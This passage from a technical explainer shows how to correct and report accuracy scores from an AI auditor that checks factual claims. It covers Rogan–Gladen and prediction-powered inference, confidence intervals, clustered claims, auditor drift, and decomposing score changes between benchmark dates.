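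Suppose an auditor with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 accepts 80% of claims. The corrected accuracy is (0.8 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 83.3%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 833 are true, and the auditor accepts 750 of those and 50 of the 167 false ones, for a total of 800. With these error rates, the raw score is too low when the true accuracy is above 75% and too high when it is below 75%.

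Suppose a year passes and the auditor's knowledge goes out of date. It rejects many true claims about recent changes, so its sensitivity falls to 0.8. The target model is still right 83.3% of the time, but the auditor now accepts only 667 of the 833 true claims, plus the same 50 false ones. The model's measured accuracy is 71.7%, nearly 12 points below its true accuracy. Correcting this score with last year's sensitivity gives 69.4%, which is even less accurate. Using the new sensitivity gives the true figure of 83.3%.

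### Adding a confidence interval

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. For a corrected score, it has to allow for chance in the measured error rates as well as in the audited claims. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error, shown here without their adjustments for small samples:

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)

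Here se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, n is the number of audited claims, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true and false claims in the human-labeled sample.

Suppose the auditor accepts 800 of 1,000 claims. People label another 200 random claims and find 160 true and 40 false, and the auditor accepts 144 of the true ones and 12 of the false ones. The corrected accuracy is again 83.3%, with a margin of 8.6 points. An interval based on the 1,000 verdicts alone would have a margin of only 2.5 points, but its range of 77.5% to 82.5% would exclude the corrected estimate. Even auditing an unlimited number of claims would reduce the corrected estimate's margin only to 7.6 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

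Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with the same sensitivity and specificity. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

The 200 labels already provide a direct estimate of 80%, since people found 160 of the claims true. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines this kind of sample with the auditor's verdicts on the other claims. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average verdict and subtract the auditor's average error on the labeled sample:

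PPI estimate = share accepted among unlabeled claims − (share accepted among labeled claims − share true among labeled claims)

In the example, the auditor accepts 156 of the 200 labeled claims, or 78%, but 80% are true. Its rate on these claims is 2 points too low, so PPI adds 2 points to the auditor's overall rate of 80%, giving an estimate of 82%.

Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone if the auditor is inaccurate. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this, at least in large samples, by giving the auditor's verdicts a weight, λ:

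PPI++ estimate = share true among labeled claims + λ × (share accepted among unlabeled claims − share accepted among labeled claims)

A λ of 1 gives plain PPI, and a λ of 0 ignores the auditor. The best value here is about 0.47. The table compares the methods on the same data.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 human labels only | 80.0% | 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 83.3% | 8.6 points |
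| PPI | 82.0% | 5.7 points |
| PPI++ | 80.9% | 4.7 points |

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worst. This is consistent with *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which proves that PPI has the smaller variance in large samples. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for a Rogan–Gladen estimate to beat the human labels alone, even with unlimited automatic judgments, although one judge was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

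PPI++ gives the precision of about 279 human labels, so the auditor's 1,000 extra verdicts add as much precision as nearly 80 more human labels. Those labels would cost about $600 at the $7.50 per claim that Niwa and colleagues paid. If only the overall score is needed, an auditor is worth using when its verdicts cost less than that. The most accurate version of DeepFact-Eval, at $1.16 per claim, would cost more.

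As a rule of thumb, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends a squared correlation of at least 0.4 between the judge's verdicts and human labels for a worthwhile gain, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The auditor in the example has a squared correlation of 0.34.

An advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that old labels can remain useful when the target model's accuracy changes. Suppose only 60% of last year's labeled claims were true, and the auditor would have accepted 66% of them, 6 points too many. Using those labels for PPI this year would mean subtracting 6 points from 80%, which gives 74%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 83.3%, provided the sensitivity and specificity had not changed. But an auditor's error rates often change when facts do, so it is safer to label a new random sample for each audit.

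### When the corrections fail

Both methods can mislead if an auditor's error rates differ between target models. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time, but one has newer training data and states more recent facts, which an outdated auditor often rejects. If the auditor's sensitivity is 0.9 for the older model and 0.8 for the newer one, their raw scores are 78% and 70%. Correcting both scores with a sensitivity of 0.9 gives 80% and 66.7%, so the correction widens a false gap from 8 points to 13.

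*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case. On biology questions from the exam-style benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Uncorrected verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. PPI++, which used separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true difference.

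Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each target model before sharing labels between them. In biology, the results were 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, a clear warning against sharing labels. The check doesn't catch every problem. In mathematics, the difference between the models' results could have been due to chance, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the two models were practically tied.

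Error rates can also differ between topics. If an auditor is less accurate on recent changes, its overall sensitivity depends on how many such claims the test contains. One solution is to measure and correct the scores for recent and stable facts separately, then combine them, weighted by each group's share of the test.

A judge's scores may need correction even if they agree well with people's. In an example Arawjo built from simulated data, a judge agreed closely with human grades but favored longer text. Its scores showed no real difference between an assistant's usual feedback and a plain-writing version, although the plain version was 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale. PPI with 15 human labels per version estimated the difference at 1.43 points.

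Small labeled samples cause other problems. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition, with 15 as the absolute minimum. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found that choosing λ from the data made intervals too narrow with 40 or fewer labels, so the study fixed λ at 1 for its human-labeled data. Arawjo's software instead uses a more cautious method to choose λ. Even 30 labels are too few to detect small changes. On their own, they give a margin of error of about 14 points at 80% accuracy.

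Reweighting cannot help if the auditor never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with AI agents in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the automated judge flagged none. Similarly, if an auditor accepts every claim, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an accuracy of at least 100%, however many claims are false.

### Claims from the same answer

The margins above assume that the claims are independent, as they might be if each came from a separate short answer. But claims from one long answer are often right or wrong together. For example, if a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes may be false.

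*The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, measured a similar effect. Its 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts, and responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171. The full set carried as much information as about 1,716 independent responses, so the study's published intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow.

When all answers contain the same number of claims, k, with a correlation of r between them, the effective number of claims is:

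total claims / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With the same correlation, 1,000 claims from 50 answers of 20 claims each give about as much precision as 235 independent claims. The margin of error for a raw score of 80% therefore rises from 2.5 to 5.1 points.

The *cluster bootstrap* makes it unnecessary to estimate the correlation. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) uses it for errors planted in the same research paper. For an audit, a program draws whole answers at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set, then recalculates the score from all their claims. It repeats both steps several thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. The human-labeled sample must also be resampled by whole answer if several of its claims come from one answer.

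### When the auditor is replaced

An auditor's own model may not stay available for long. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) counts five versions of Anthropic's Opus released between February and September 2026. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested how such updates affect essay grades on a Brazilian exam with a 1,000-point scale. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 4.5 shifted the average grade by 45 points, and the next update shifted it by 133 points in the opposite direction, so an auditor cannot reliably predict the effect of one update from the effect of the last.

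*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to use the same criteria and graders when comparing models, versions or dates. This removes score differences caused by changing the auditor, but an unchanged auditor can still go out of date, as in the example where the score fell to 71.7%.

Rerunning old labeled claims helps show whether an auditor has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) makes this check continuous by having the auditor regularly regrade a fixed set of human-labeled examples. In tests, the method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. It also accounts for repeated checking, which ordinary tests do not. A standard test run after every new grade raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

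The examples are fixed, so the method cannot show whether an unchanged auditor is rejecting new facts. Maintainers still need to label new claims to check for this.

### Explaining a change between two dates

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 short questions, and a developer's model scores 80% in December 2025. In December 2026, the developer's new model scores 74%, but by then the maintainers have also updated the key, replaced the auditor and written new questions. To separate the effects of these changes, they can:

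1. Save the old model's answers, along with the old key, the auditor's prompt and settings, and any web pages it retrieved.
2. Rescore the saved answers with only the key changed.
3. Rescore them with only the auditor changed.
4. Rescore them with both changed.
5. Run the old model on the new questions, if it is still available, and score it with the new key and auditor.

The table gives invented results.

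| Target model | Questions | Key | Auditor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | Old | 80% |
| Old | Old | New | Old | 72% |
| Old | Old | Old | New | 82% |
| Old | Old | New | New | 77% |
| Old | New | New | New | 70% |
| New | New | New | New | 74% |

The new key and auditor together lower the old model's score by 3 points, and the new questions lower it by another 7. The new model scores 4 points higher than the old one on the same questions, so the developer's model has apparently improved even though the published score fell by 6 points.

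The effect of the new key depends on the auditor. The new key lowers the score by 8 points with the old auditor but by 5 with the new one. This could happen if the old auditor wrongly rejected some answers that matched the updated key. The maintainers can report both figures or their average, 6.5 points.

They can also separate corrections to the key from changes in the world by rescoring the saved answers with the new key but keeping the as-of date in December 2025. If the old auditor then gives 79%, corrections account for 1 of the 8 points. The other 7 come from answers that have since gone out of date.

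The confidence interval for the 4-point improvement should account for both models having answered the same questions. If the new model got 120 questions right that the old one missed, and missed 80 that the old one got right, the margin of error is about 2.8 points. Treating the scores as separate samples would give 3.9 points. Neither margin covers the auditor's mistakes, which may differ between the two models, so a firm conclusion also requires human labels for both models' answers.

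It also helps to check whether the gain appears in most topics. In *Position*, Oh (2026) examined ten public leaderboards and found that many rankings depended on a few tasks. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the winner's lead was very small relative to the variation between tasks, was inconsistent across tasks, or could disappear if a few tasks were removed.

Some of these runs may be impossible. If the old auditor is no longer available, the maintainers can still compare the first score with the two from the new auditor. They can then attribute a gain of 2 points to the auditor and a loss of 5 to the key. If the old target model is gone, they can run the new one on the old questions, although it may have seen them in training. They can also include an open-weight model with search turned off in every audit. Its saved copy does not change, so its scores can show whether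 new questions are harder.

### What a report must state

Readers can interpret a score only if they know how the audit produced it. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the AAIMES Network asks evaluators to publish the judge's prompt and version, the extent of human checking, and confidence intervals, and to say whether any correct answers change over time, such as the name of Canada's prime minister. Arawjo and Fiedler add details about the human labels and the correction. The table uses the earlier example to show these items alongside those needed because facts change.

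| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target model | Exact version and settings, date of the answers |
| As-of date | December 1, 2026 |
| Questions and key | Version numbers and a link to the change log |
| Auditor | Exact model version, prompt and settings, date of the run |
| Search access | None for the target model; web search for the auditor, with retrieved pages saved |
| Abstentions | 50 of 1,000 claims, counted as rejections |
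| Human labels | 200 claims, chosen at random from this audit |
| Auditor's error rates | Sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7 |
| Raw score | 80.0% |
| Corrected score | 80.9% by PPI++, with a 95% interval of 76.2–85.6% |

The report needs to state how it counts abstentions, since excluding the 50 here would raise the raw score to 84.2%. The same rule has to apply to the human-labeled sample, or the error rates measured on that sample will not match the verdicts they are used to correct.
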